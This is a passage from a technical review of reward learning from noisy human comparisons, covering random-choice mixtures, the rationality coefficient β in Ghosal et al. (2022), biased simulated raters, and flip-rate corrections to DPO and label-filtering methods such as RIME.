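
The mixture's loss can't exceed log(2/ε), which is 3.0 when ε = 0.1, because the possibility of a random choice gives every label a probability of at least ε/2. At that ε, the gradient from a label that contradicts the network is largest when the predicted reward gap is about 1.5, and it falls towards zero as the gap grows. Labels that mildly disagree with the network therefore still correct it, while very implausible ones have almost no effect. Some losses designed for noisy labels limit the influence of outliers in a similar way without assuming a particular kind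 of rater.

This protection is incomplete. Ibarz and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some comparisons in their simulations. At the error rates they had seen in people, the effect was minor in most games, but performance fell significantly in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and few comparisons are informative. Since they didn't repeat the test without the mixture, the result doesn't show how much it helped in the other games.

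### When the current estimate is wrong

The mixture identifies likely slips by comparing labels with the network's current prediction, so if that prediction is wrong, a label that looks like a slip may be correct. Suppose the network wrongly predicts that A is better than B by 6. A careful rater's label for B then pulls the estimate with a strength of 0.04, and it takes about 23 such labels to pull as hard as one would under the pure Boltzmann model.

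The danger is small at the start of training, when predicted gaps are near zero and the two models have almost the same effect on the network. It grows when the network becomes confident from a few labels, or when the policy starts producing behaviour that raters have not yet judged. Correct labels are also most useful in these cases.

Adding random choices to the Boltzmann model makes the loss non-convex. A convex loss has a single valley, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a worse one. The pure Boltzmann loss is convex in the predicted gap, and stays convex when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The mixture's loss flattens at its upper limit, which can create several valleys.

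Suppose the reward of an answer is w times the number of sources it cites, with β = 1. In one comparison, a rater chose the answer with ten more sources. In five others, raters chose the answer with one source fewer. The Boltzmann loss has one minimum, at w ≈ 0.1, which is positive because the first comparison involves such a large difference in sources. The mixture with ε = 0.1 also has a local minimum near 0.1, where the total loss is 4.04. But any w below −2 fits better, and the loss approaches 3.25 as w becomes more negative and the mixture increasingly attributes the first label to random choice. Between these two regions, the loss rises to a local maximum of about 5.4. An algorithm that starts from w = 0 and takes small steps downhill therefore stops at 0.1. If it starts from w = −1, it makes w more negative, so that citing more sources lowers the reward.

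The training loss of a neural network is not guaranteed to be convex under either noise model, so the mixture's non-convexity matters less for neural networks in theory. The mixture's small gradients on confident mistakes still affect them.

### Why a lower β is not a substitute

Instead of using a mixture, a team that expects careless raters could keep the Boltzmann model and lower the assumed coefficient β̂. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) presents both approaches, with one model in which a rater switches between careful and careless modes and another in which a single parameter scales the Bradley-Terry model from fully committed answers to random ones.

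Lowering β̂ and adding random choices both raise the expected error rate, but by different amounts at different gaps. For the Boltzmann model to predict 5% errors at a gap of 6, β̂ must be about 0.49. It then predicts 38% errors at a gap of 1, compared with 29% for the mixture with β = 1 and ε = 0.1. Lowering β̂ to account for occasional mistakes on easy comparisons therefore also makes the model predict more mistakes on close ones.

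A small example shows how this can affect what the algorithm learns. Suppose there are two candidate rewards, equally likely at first, and each is the other with its sign reversed. The true one is supported by two labels at a gap of 1 and contradicted by one label at a gap of 3, where the rater slipped. Because σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, under the Boltzmann model each supporting label multiplies the odds of the true reward by e^β̂ and the contradicting label divides them by e^(3β̂). The log-odds are therefore

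β̂ + β̂ − 3β̂ = −β̂,

which is negative for every positive β̂. The probabilities of the true reward are:

| Assumed β̂ | Pure Boltzmann | Mixture with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 27% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 12% | 61% |
| 3 | 5% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 95% |

Lowering β̂ in the Boltzmann model reduces the influence of the bad label and the two good ones by the same proportion. At best, the result approaches 50%, where the algorithm has learned nothing.

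In the mixture with ε = 0.1, one label can change the odds by a factor of at most 19, the ratio of 95% to 5%. At β̂ = 10, all three labels come close to this limit, so the two good labels outweigh the bad one and the odds are about 19 to 1 in favor of the right reward. At β̂ = 1, each good label multiplies the odds by only 2.4, while the bad one divides them by 9.8, so the wrong reward still comes out more likely. A random-choice rate therefore helps most with a high β̂, a combination that describes a rater who judges well except during occasional lapses of attention.

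Whether that description is right depends on the rater. If the rater follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, mistakes are rare at a gap of 3 and common at a gap of 1, so 27% is the correct conclusion from these three labels and the mixture's 95% is much too high.

### Inattentive answers that follow a habit

An inattentive rater may not flip a fair coin. Some always click the first option. If q is the probability that an inattentive rater picks the first option, the formula becomes

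P(first chosen) = (1 − ε)σ(βΔ) + εq,

where Δ is the first option's reward minus the second's. The usual mixture has q = 1/2. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* allows for this kind of imbalance by fitting separate lapse rates to the two ends of the curve, which correspond to εq and ε(1 − q).

If a rater always picks the first option when inattentive and ε = 0.1, the error rate at very large gaps is 10% when the better option is second and zero when it is first. Showing each pair in random order averages these to 5%, and if the algorithm ignores the order, the choices follow the uniform mixture exactly. Recording the order gives more information, because only a choice of the first option can be careless. When the network predicts a gap of 6 in favor of the option the rater rejected, a choice of the first option has a pull of 0.02, while a choice of the second keeps the full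 Boltzmann pull of 0.998.

Showing the answers in a fixed order is riskier. If a company always shows its new model's answer first, and the two answers are equally good, raters with this habit choose the new one 55% of the time. Fitting the Boltzmann model to these choices gives the new answer a false reward advantage of 0.20. The uniform mixture with the same ε gives a slightly larger error, 0.22, because it corrects for random choices that would have pulled a real preference toward 50%.

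Randomizing the order of the answers doesn't help when a rater's habit concerns their content. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who fall back on a default when their attention is limited, such as a preference for concise answers or familiar formats. A Bradley-Terry reward can represent such a default perfectly, so a good fit doesn't rule it out. But the learned ranking is wrong wherever the default outweighs what the rater noticed about the answers' real merits. The paper also finds that, without further restrictions, many combinations of reward, attention and defaults explain the same choices equally well. Replacing the coin flip with a more realistic default therefore requires evidence about raters beyond their comparisons.

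*Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* (Bak and Pillow, 2018) covers choices among more than two options. It gives a lapsing observer a separate probability for each response, regardless of what is on the screen, and counts a failure to respond as another response. A similar extension could suit Christiano and colleagues' interface, where someone pressing the four answer keys at random would declare a tie a quarter of the time, a response the two-way coin flip does not include.

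The rate of inattention may also change during a session. *Experimetrics* suggests a tremble probability that starts high and decays as people gain experience, because early random answers often come from not understanding the task. Fatigue would instead raise the rate over time. A constant ε assumes that a rater's first and thousandth labels are equally likely to be random.

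## What Ghosal et al. (2022) found about the rationality coefficient

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much the rationality coefficient assumed by a learning algorithm matters. They compared leaving the assumed coefficient β̂ at 1 for every person and every kind of feedback, as many earlier papers had done, with fitting it separately to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. Every model of a person in the paper starts from Boltzmann choice, so random choice appears only as the end point β = 0. None of the experiments fits a random-choice mixture.

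For comparisons, Ghosal et al. (2022) use the usual formula for pairs. For an emergency stop, the person sees the robot's planned route and picks the step where it should halt. The probability of each stopping point is proportional to e raised to β times the reward collected by then. For a demonstration, the person steers, and each move is a Boltzmann choice among the available moves, based on immediate and future reward. There is no obvious reason one β should fit all three, since steering well is often harder than judging two finished routes.

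### How calibration works

Calibration uses a reward that the algorithm already knows. The person learns, for example, how many points each colour of floor tile is worth, and then gives feedback as if those points were their own goal. Because the reward is known, β is the only unknown, and the algorithm picks the value that makes the person's choices most probable. For comparisons, it maximizes

Σ log σ(βΔᵢ),

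where Δᵢ is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one, so it is negative for a mistake. At the maximum, the total reward of the options the person chose equals the total that the model predicts. If someone answers 20 comparisons with a gap of 1 and gets 15 right, then σ(β̂) = 0.75 and β̂ = 1.10. If all 20 answers are right, no finite β̂ is best, because a higher value always fits better.

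In the simulations, the algorithm calibrated β̂ on four random rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each. It then kept β̂ fixed and learned an unknown reward from five more pieces. Ghosal and colleagues report mean errors in β̂ of 0.05 to 0.06 for the three feedback types, but not the true values of β. For comparisons, the true values must have been small, because the standard error from twenty answers is at least about a third of β, even if every pair has the most informative reward gap. An average error of 0.06 is plausible if β is about 0.2, but not if it is 1.

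### Overestimating β does more harm

The simulated person moves around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in the bottom-right corner. A reward function is four numbers, one per colour, whose squares add up to 1. The algorithm considers 1,000 candidate rewards and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each after the feedback. It then averages the candidates, weighted by probability, and finds the best behaviour under the average. The score is the normalized regret,

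1 − (R_learned − R_random) / (R_best − R_random),

where the three R's are the true rewards earned by the learned behaviour, by random behaviour and by the best possible behaviour. A score of 0 is therefore optimal, and 1 is no better than random.

When the simulated person was much noisier than β = 1, assuming β̂ = 1 led to far more regret than fitting β̂. Fitting β̂ did about as well as an oracle that knew the true β. When the person was more reliable than β = 1, the fixed value was too low, but this added little regret. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that someone who can't estimate β well should err on the low side.

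Underestimating β did worsen results on the second measure, the squared error of the four reward numbers. Ghosal et al. attribute the difference between the two measures to constant shifts in the reward, which can leave behaviour unchanged. Another likely reason is that a low β̂ leaves many candidate rewards plausible, and the average of many unit-length rewards is shorter than any of them. A shortened reward has a large squared error even if it points in the right direction and leads to the same route.

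Overestimation did so much harm partly because there was little feedback. With four colours and five comparisons, as many as 30 of the 32 possible patterns of answers fit some reward perfectly. When some answers are wrong, an algorithm that assumes almost no mistakes therefore usually finds rewards that fit all five answers and discards the true reward. With a low β̂, each answer is weaker evidence against a reward that doesn't fit it, and correct answers partly offset the wrong ones.

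The harm from a β̂ that is too high also depends on the reward having a fixed scale. A neural reward model trained only on comparisons can usually compensate by shrinking its rewards, so the grid result applies when something else fixes the scale, such as a penalty on large rewards.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the asymmetry with a different algorithm, which learns from demonstrations in grids. It pairs four true values of β with the same four assumed values, over 30 random seeds. Slightly underestimating β worked better than overestimating it, most clearly when the algorithm had little data.

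Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, tested a more extreme overestimate, with a simulated rater whose β was 0.01 and an algorithm that assumed 5. On a scale where 100 is near-optimal and 0 is random, performance fell from 80 to 20 on one grid and from 59 to 47 on another. At a β of 0.01, the rater gives the right answer only 51% of the time even when the gap is 5, so the labels contained almost no information. The experiment had no comparison run in which the algorithm assumed the correct β, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the wrong β̂.

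### The three propositions

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions. The first two are false as stated, and the third needs a narrower reading.

Proposition 1 states that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any finite β̂. Suppose the true reward gap between two options is 1 and the person correctly picks the better one. At β̂ = 1, the true reward gives this choice a probability of 0.73, but a reward with a gap of 2 gives it 0.88, so the true reward does not maximize the likelihood. The proof uses only the numerator of the choice probability, the chosen option's term, and omits the denominator, the sum over all options.

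The proposition still fails when the length of the reward vector is fixed. Suppose the chosen route has one more red tile and one fewer blue tile than the other. If the true reward is 1 per red tile and 0 per blue tile, the reward gap between the routes is 1. A reward of 0.71 for red and −0.71 for blue has the same length but a gap of 1.41, and gives the label a probability of 0.80.

A weaker claim holds for a single comparison. At any positive β̂, a correct label is more probable under the true reward than under any reward that ranks the pair the other way. But if β̂ is too low, several labels together can be more probable under a reward that contradicts some of them than under the true reward, even if the person never makes a mistake.

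Suppose again that only red tiles count, and that a rater compares two pairs of routes. In the first pair, route A has one more red tile and four more blue tiles than route B. In the second, A has one more red tile and one fewer blue tile. A perfect rater picks A both times. A rival reward that counts only blue tiles scores A 4 higher than B in the first pair and 1 lower in the second. At β̂ = 1, the two labels together favour the true reward by 2 to 1. At β̂ = 0.1, they slightly favour the rival, because mistakes are treated as likely on every pair, so the rival loses less from the second label than it gains from its larger gap on the first. With 100 copies of each label, the same β̂ favours the rival by 23 to 1. Underestimating β did almost no harm with five answers per reward, but it can do harm with a large dataset.

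Proposition 2 states that the algorithm becomes more confident as β̂ increases, but the proof covers only the two limits. At β̂ = 0, feedback changes nothing, and as β̂ grows without limit, the probability of every candidate under which the choice was not the best drops to zero. Between these limits, confidence can rise and then fall. Suppose two equally likely candidates give A an advantage of 1 and 3, and the rater picks A. The probability of the second candidate is 50% at β̂ = 0, rises to 57% at β̂ = 0.7, and falls to 51% at β̂ = 3. It returns to 50% in the limit because both candidates then predict the rater's choice with near certainty. But when two candidates disagree about which option is better, which is the case that matters for overconfidence after a mistake, the odds favoring the candidate that agrees with the rater's choice rise steadily with β̂ after one comparison.

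According to Proposition 3, the likelihood of the true reward after a mistaken choice falls exponentially as β̂ increases. For comparisons, the likelihood falls steadily, and almost exponentially once β̂Δ is large. With more options, the proof gives only an upper bound that falls exponentially, and the likelihood itself can rise first. If three options have rewards of 0, 9 and 10 and the person picks the 9, the likelihood is 33% at β̂ = 0, 38% at β̂ = 0.5 and 27% at β̂ = 1.

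The results still give a good reason to avoid a high β̂ when mistakes are likely, but the propositions don't establish that a low β̂ is harmless when mistakes are unlikely.

### People who are biased as well as noisy

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Each simulated person made Boltzmann choices with β = 1, but about distorted values:

- Under **myopia**, the person discounts later rewards too steeply.
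- Under the **extremal** bias, the person gives too much weight to the most intense moment of a route. At full strength, only the single highest reward on the route counts.
- Under **optimism**, the person overestimates the chance that moves will turn out well. A negative setting produces pessimism.

No β makes the Boltzmann model correct for such people. Suppose one route gives 1 point immediately and another gives 3 points three steps later. At β = 1, an unbiased person picks the second route 88% of the time. A myopic person who halves the value of a reward for each step of delay values the second route at only 0.375 points, and picks it 35% of the time. A Boltzmann model with any positive β predicts that this person will pick the better route more than half the time. Lowering β̂ towards zero makes the algorithm give this person's choices less weight, but gives it no information about the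 direction of their bias.

Even so, fitting β̂ reduced regret for demonstrations with myopia and with the extremal bias. With both at medium strength, the results were:

| Method | Normalized regret (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Fixed β̂ = 1 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| Fitted β̂ | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| True model of the biases | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

The fitted coefficient recovered most of the loss in this case, and the remaining gap between it and the true model was well within the error. In other settings, the gap was often large. Fitting also helped with myopic comparisons, though even the true model could recover the reward only over a narrower range of discount rates. With myopic emergency stops, the improvement was slight and not significant. In a small driving simulation with three lanes and other cars, fitting helped with both myopia and the extremal bias.

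Much of the benefit of fitting β̂ probably comes from trusting biased people less. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the fixed β̂ from 1 to 0.5 for myopic demonstrations, the results moved closer to those with a fitted β̂. Raising the fixed value to 5 made the results worse.

Fitting β̂ didn't help when the person was optimistic, because the best value varied a lot from one reward to another, and a value fitted on the calibration rewards did not carry over to a new one. For a myopic person, the best β̂ stayed nearly constant, but the reward can still be hard to identify. With a discount factor of 0.1, a reward two steps away keeps only 1% of its value, and the person's behaviour is about equally compatible with all the candidate rewards. The Boltzmann model can therefore describe that behaviour quite well without identifying the goal behind it.

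### Why comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations

Ghosal et al. (2022) found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when the rationality coefficient β is low, and less informative when it is high, even when the person is equally rational in both. They measured information gain, the average reduction in the algorithm's uncertainty about the reward. The result at low β may seem surprising, because a person giving a demonstration picks from everything the robot could do instead of from two options.

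They explain this with a toy problem, illustrated here with example numbers. A person cares about either the left or the right side of a room, and either likes or dislikes things there, which gives four equally likely reward functions. Each side has two bold options and 20 mild ones. On the side the person cares about, one bold option is worth 2 and the other −2, while half of the mild options are worth 1 and half −1. Switching between liking and disliking reverses these signs. Every option on the other side is worth 0. A demonstration is a free choice among all 44 options, and a comparison offers the two bold options on one side.

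| β | Information from a demonstration | Information from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 2 | 1.24 bits | 0.50 bits |

At β = 0.5, the demonstrator usually picks a mild option or one on the wrong side, which reveals little. The comparison excludes these options. At β = 2, the demonstrator usually picks a good option, which reveals both the side and the preference. The comparison can then give at most half a bit of information on average, because the algorithm has to guess which side to ask about and guesses wrong half the time.

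### How β̂ changes the questions

An algorithm that chooses its own questions uses β̂ both to predict which question will be most informative and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated the effects of these two uses by applying the correct coefficients in one step, both or neither.

In Ghosal et al.'s main test, the person was almost random at demonstrations (β = 0.1), fairly reliable with emergency stops (β = 1) and very reliable at comparisons (β = 10). The correct coefficients mattered most for choosing questions, because they led the algorithm to avoid demonstrations. Once the algorithm asked for comparisons, interpreting the answers with β̂ = 1 only underestimated how reliable the person was.

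In a second test, the algorithm assumed β̂ = 10 for every feedback type, while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. It mostly asked for demonstrations whether it used the assumed or the true values, so its choice of questions changed little. The correct coefficients now mattered most for interpreting the answers, since the assumed value was at least ten times too high. When comparisons were the most reliable type and β̂ was again too high for every type, the correct coefficients mattered both for choosing questions and for interpreting answers.

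These results are evidence against fixed procedures such as collecting demonstrations first and refining the reward with comparisons later, which may waste effort if the person is bad at demonstrating. However, the analysis doesn't account for the time or effort each type of feedback takes. A demonstration that takes ten times as long as a comparison would need to be much more informative to be worth requesting.

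Baur and colleagues found that combining feedback types also limits the damage from a bad one. With demonstrations, ratings and stops available, their algorithm kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons were nearly random. It kept only 38% to 50% on the two main grids when the demonstrations were corrupted instead. An error in the β̂ for demonstrations may therefore be especially harmful, although, as before, those demonstrations were also much less informative.

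### The user study

The simulations can't show whether fitting β̂ helps with people, so Ghosal and colleagues recruited seven participants, aged 21 to 58. For each of five known rewards, every participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons. The algorithm fitted β̂ on four of the rewards and then tried to learn the fifth as if it were unknown. Repeating this with each reward as the unknown one gave five trials per person and 35 in total.

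The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard. The grid moved at six steps per second, and if the participant pressed nothing, the agent kept moving in its last direction. Comparisons were easy because participants had unlimited time, saw both routes drawn on the map, and could read how many steps each route took on each colour.

| Feedback | p-value, fitted β̂ against β̂ = 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
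| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Active choice between the two | 0.0001 |

Fitting β̂ significantly improved learning from demonstrations, and the benefit was particularly large when the algorithm chose which type of feedback to request. Fitting β̂ did not significantly improve learning from comparisons, the type of feedback closest to the preference labels used for language models.

This null result fits the simulations. Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so β̂ = 1 was probably too low, but underestimating β does little harm with so few answers. Fitting β could still help with raters who make many mistakes, but the study's only evidence that it helps with comparisons comes from simulated raters who follow the Boltzmann model or a biased version of it.

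The p-values are also less reliable than they look, because the tests treated the 35 trials as separate observations. Each person contributed five trials, and someone who steers poorly does so in all five. The result for active choice is strong enough that it may well remain significant after a correction, but the result for demonstrations might not.

### Doing without a known reward

Calibration requires giving people a goal and having them answer as if it were their own, which is hard to do outside an experiment. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose calibration for its simplicity, and they name methods without it as future work. They cite earlier success with a similar approach in a driving simulator.

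Even where calibration is possible, the resulting β̂ may not apply to real preferences. Participants in Ghosal et al. (2022) could work out the better route by multiplying tile counts by points. Someone comparing two chatbot answers isn't given point values, so they must decide what matters as well as which answer has more of it. A β̂ estimated from questions with a stated goal is therefore likely to be too high for real preferences, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

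Ghosal and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could instead estimate β̂ from ordinary feedback by averaging over the possible rewards. This requires a constraint that separates β from the size of the reward, such as the fixed reward length in their grid. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward together with a rationality that varies with recorded features of each comparison. It separates the two by fixing one part of the rationality function in advance.

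Many later papers still use one β throughout. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same symbol β for demonstrations, comparisons, stops and corrections. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) used simulated raters to study how to choose comparisons, and tuned a single β so that about 95% of the raters' answers matched the true reward. This is convenient for evaluating ways to choose comparisons, but it leaves out the problem of not knowing β.

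### A different β for each answer or feature

Other researchers vary β more finely than by feedback type. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's answer is likely to match their true preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

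Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for every label. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias such as anchoring, and the label gets

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. They tested this on questions with known right answers and simulated labels, three of which favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the right answer. On the larger of two datasets, the resulting chatbot gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. With fixed β values from 0.1 to 1, it was right less than 2% of the time.

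No fixed β could have solved this problem, because if three of four labels favour the wrong answer, the best fit gives that answer the higher reward at every positive β. Changing β changes only the size of the gap. When β can differ between labels, the right answer gets the higher reward if its label has more than three times the β of each opposing label. The judge therefore has to recognize the bias to overturn the majority. For kinds of bias that it detected more than 85% of the time, the share of right answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β, but for kinds it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

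This β is also better understood as a weight on each label, based on a language model's estimate of the label's reliability, than as a description of the rater. Because it depends on which answer the person chose, the probabilities of the two possible answers need not add up to 1. For example, if the reward gap is 1, and β would be 1 for choosing the higher-reward answer and 0.2 for choosing the other, they add up to 1.18. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a model to discount what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

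A person can also be careful about one aspect of a task and careless about another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such gaps in demonstrations. If someone carrying a cup always keeps it upright but passes other people at widely varying distances, the demonstrations probably say little about the right distance. In a follow-up, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this diagnosis to choose comparisons, with a separate β for each feature in each question. The reward gap in the Boltzmann formula becomes

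Σ βₗ wₗ (φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)),

where φₗ measures feature l of each option and wₗ is its weight in the reward. Setting βₗ to zero means that the person ignored that feature. The robot tells the person which features it is unsure about, asks them to focus on those, and sets βₗ to zero for the rest.

In a study with 12 people, both the explanations and a prior that treated the poorly demonstrated features as unknown significantly improved the learned reward after 10 comparisons. But the robot assigned the coefficients instead of measuring them, and the study didn't test whether people ignored the other features. One participant preferred to balance all the features, and another was unsure how much priority to give the feature in question. In simulations where simulated people followed the instruction exactly, performance with one poorly demonstrated feature peaked early and then declined, because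 the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

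## Training on labels that may be wrong

Lowering β̂ makes an algorithm trust every label from a rater less. Other methods assume that most labels are right and some are simply wrong, and try to limit the harm from the wrong ones. Researchers usually measure that harm with the simulated raters of Lee and colleagues, which all come from one formula. The rater adds up the rewards in each clip, multiplying a reward by γ once for every step left until the clip ends, and makes a Boltzmann choice between the two totals. The perfect rater has γ = 1 and an infinite β. Each of the others changes one thing:

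- The Boltzmann rater has β = 1.
- The short-sighted rater has γ = 0.9. In a 50-step clip with even rewards, the last ten steps then carry 65% of the weight.
- The skipping rater declines a pair if neither clip earns more than a threshold.
- The undecided rater declares a tie if the gap is below a threshold.
- The mistaken rater picks the better clip, then reverses the label with probability 0.1.

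Both thresholds are a tenth of what the robot currently earns over a clip of that length, so they rise as the robot improves.

Lee and colleagues tested a version of Christiano and colleagues' method and a newer algorithm, PEBBLE, which first lets the robot explore without any labels. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, later ran PEBBLE with most of the same raters. The walking scores below can reach 1,000, and the robot-arm scores are success rates:

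| Simulated rater | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Undecided | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistaken, 10% reversed | 749 | – | 93% | – |
| Mistaken, 30% reversed | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

The results vary a lot between runs, especially for the hammer, so only the large differences are meaningful. Reversing 30% of the labels did far more harm than short-sightedness, even though those runs had twice as many labels as the runs with 10% reversed. The table doesn't include a Boltzmann rater. Its error rate would differ between tasks because their rewards have different scales, so β = 1 can mean near-perfect choices in one task and near-random choices in another.

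The undecided and skipping raters did at least as well as the perfect one, and Lee and colleagues also found them more useful on the Quadruped task. One likely reason is that a perfect rater does not fit the Boltzmann likelihood either. It always picks the clip with the higher true reward, so the loss pushes the two predicted rewards apart as hard when the true gap is 0.01 as when it is 10. A tie label instead trains the model to predict similar rewards for both clips.

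### Corrections that assume a flip rate

If labels are reversed with a known probability p, the training loss can account for it. The mixture likelihood does this by changing the predicted probability of a label, while two popular alternatives combine standard losses. Both alternatives come from work on direct preference optimization (DPO), in which an answer's reward is the penalty strength τ times the log of how many times more likely the chatbot has become to give that answer.

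Let Δ be the predicted reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so that a negative Δ means the label contradicts the prediction. The standard loss is L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ), and the three corrections are:

- mixture: −log[(1 − p)σ(Δ) + pσ(−Δ)]
- conservative DPO: (1 − p)L(Δ) + pL(−Δ)
- robust DPO: [(1 − p)L(Δ) − pL(−Δ)] / (1 − 2p)

Mitchell (2023) introduced the conservative loss, a form of label smoothing that replaces a label of 1 with, say, 0.95. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced the robust loss, which subtracts the loss of the opposite label, whereas the conservative loss adds it.

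Differentiating shows how hard each label pulls on the predicted gap. The standard pull is σ(−Δ). The conservative loss subtracts p from it, and the robust loss adds p/(1 − 2p). With p = 0.05, the pulls are:

| Loss | Label agrees with a gap of 6 | Predicted gap is 0 | Label contradicts a gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.002 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Conservative | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robust | 0.06 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
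| Mixture | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Only the mixture treats the surprising label as a probable mistake. The other two fix the weights on the two standard losses in advance, so they shift every pull by the same constant, whatever the network predicts.

The robust loss corrects for flipped labels on average. Suppose the network rightly predicts a gap of 6, and 19 of 20 labels agree with it. Each correct label has a loss of −0.33 and the flipped one has a loss of 6.34. The average is 0.0025, the same as the standard loss of a correct label. The flipped label still produces a large gradient in the wrong direction, but the small gradients from the 19 correct labels together offset it.

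Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so with enough labels the flips don't bias the result. They also bound the trained chatbot's error when the model belongs to a simple class and the data cover the answers well. The bound grows as 1/(1 − 2p) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Matching the bound for labels without flips therefore takes 1.2 times as many labels at p = 0.05, 6 times as many at 0.3 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

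The conservative loss stops the network from becoming too confident. When a label agrees with the network's prediction and the predicted gap is above ln((1 − p)/p), which is 2.94 at p = 0.05, the loss pushes the gap back down. But it doesn't undo the flips. If the true gap is 2, raters whose labels flip 5% of the time choose the better answer 84.3% of the time. With unlimited labels, fitting the standard loss gives a gap of 1.68, and fitting the conservative loss gives 1.44. The flips move the observed share of choices for the better answer towards one half, and the smoothing moves it further.

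Ray Chowdhury and colleagues describe the mixture loss as biased too, because its average over flipped labels differs from the standard loss on clean ones. The loss's value is biased in this sense, but its minimum is still at the true gap when labels are unlimited and are Boltzmann choices with random flips, because the mixture is then the correct likelihood.

The robust loss has a practical weakness of its own. Preference datasets often have just one label per pair, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling without limit as the predicted gap grows. At p = 0.05, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to that gap never drops below 0.056, even on labels that the model already predicts almost perfectly. The growth has to be limited some other way, such as by ending training early or capping the size of the model's scores. Still, in tests on film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful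 and harmless answers, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found that robust DPO coped better with added noise than standard or conservative DPO.

### Guessing the flip rate wrongly

All three corrections need a value for p, which nobody knows for real raters. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known in their proofs and tune it by cross-validation in practice. The example above, with a true gap of 2 and a true flip rate of 5%, shows what a wrong guess does to the gap learned from unlimited labels on one pair:

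| Assumed flip rate | Robust or mixture | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| 0.10 | 2.56 | 1.23 |
| 0.15 | 4.56 | 1.05 |
| 0.20 | no finite gap | 0.87 |

For the robust and mixture losses, overestimating the rate of wrong labels is much worse than underestimating it by the same amount. At an assumed rate of 20%, raters should agree at most 80% of the time, so if they agree 84% of the time, no reward gap is large enough to fit the data. The conservative loss is less sensitive to a high guess, but it gives the wrong gap at every positive setting. None of these errors changes which of the two answers ranks higher, so a wrong guess matters mainly when training a policy.

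Wrong guesses about the flip rate also make some published comparisons hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues found only marginal gains from label smoothing with their mistaken rater. They wrote that they were following Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues, but they smoothed the labels, whereas Ibarz and colleagues adjusted the predicted probability. Lee and colleagues therefore tested the conservative loss, not the mixture, and they assumed a flip rate of 5% when the true rate was 10%. Cheng and colleagues found that smoothing hardly helped when 30% of labels were wrong, but they also used a setting that corresponds to 5%. Neither result is much evidence about the mixture, or about smoothing at the right rate.

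### Finding and reversing suspect labels

Instead of changing the loss for every label, an algorithm can try to identify the bad ones. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so early in training a label with a high loss is more likely to be wrong. RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, builds on PEBBLE and works as follows:

1. While the robot explores without labels, it earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The reward network learns to predict this artificial reward, which gives it a better starting point than random parameters.
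2. After raters label some pairs, the algorithm computes the standard loss of every label.
3. It keeps labels whose loss is below a moving threshold, −ln ρ + ρ/2 + ws. Here ρ is the highest loss among the labels used in the previous update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and w falls from 3 to 1 during training.
4. It reverses labels whose loss is above 6.9, meaning that the network gave them less than a one-in-a-thousand chance.
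5. It trains on the kept and reversed labels, leaves out the rest, and repeats the check at the next update.

The term ws makes the filter lenient at first. As the robot improves, it produces unfamiliar clips, and correct labels on those clips can have high losses too.

Reversing an implausible label goes further than the mixture, which gives such a label almost no influence. RIME turns a label that contradicts a predicted gap of 7 into evidence for that gap, which is dangerous if the network's prediction is wrong.

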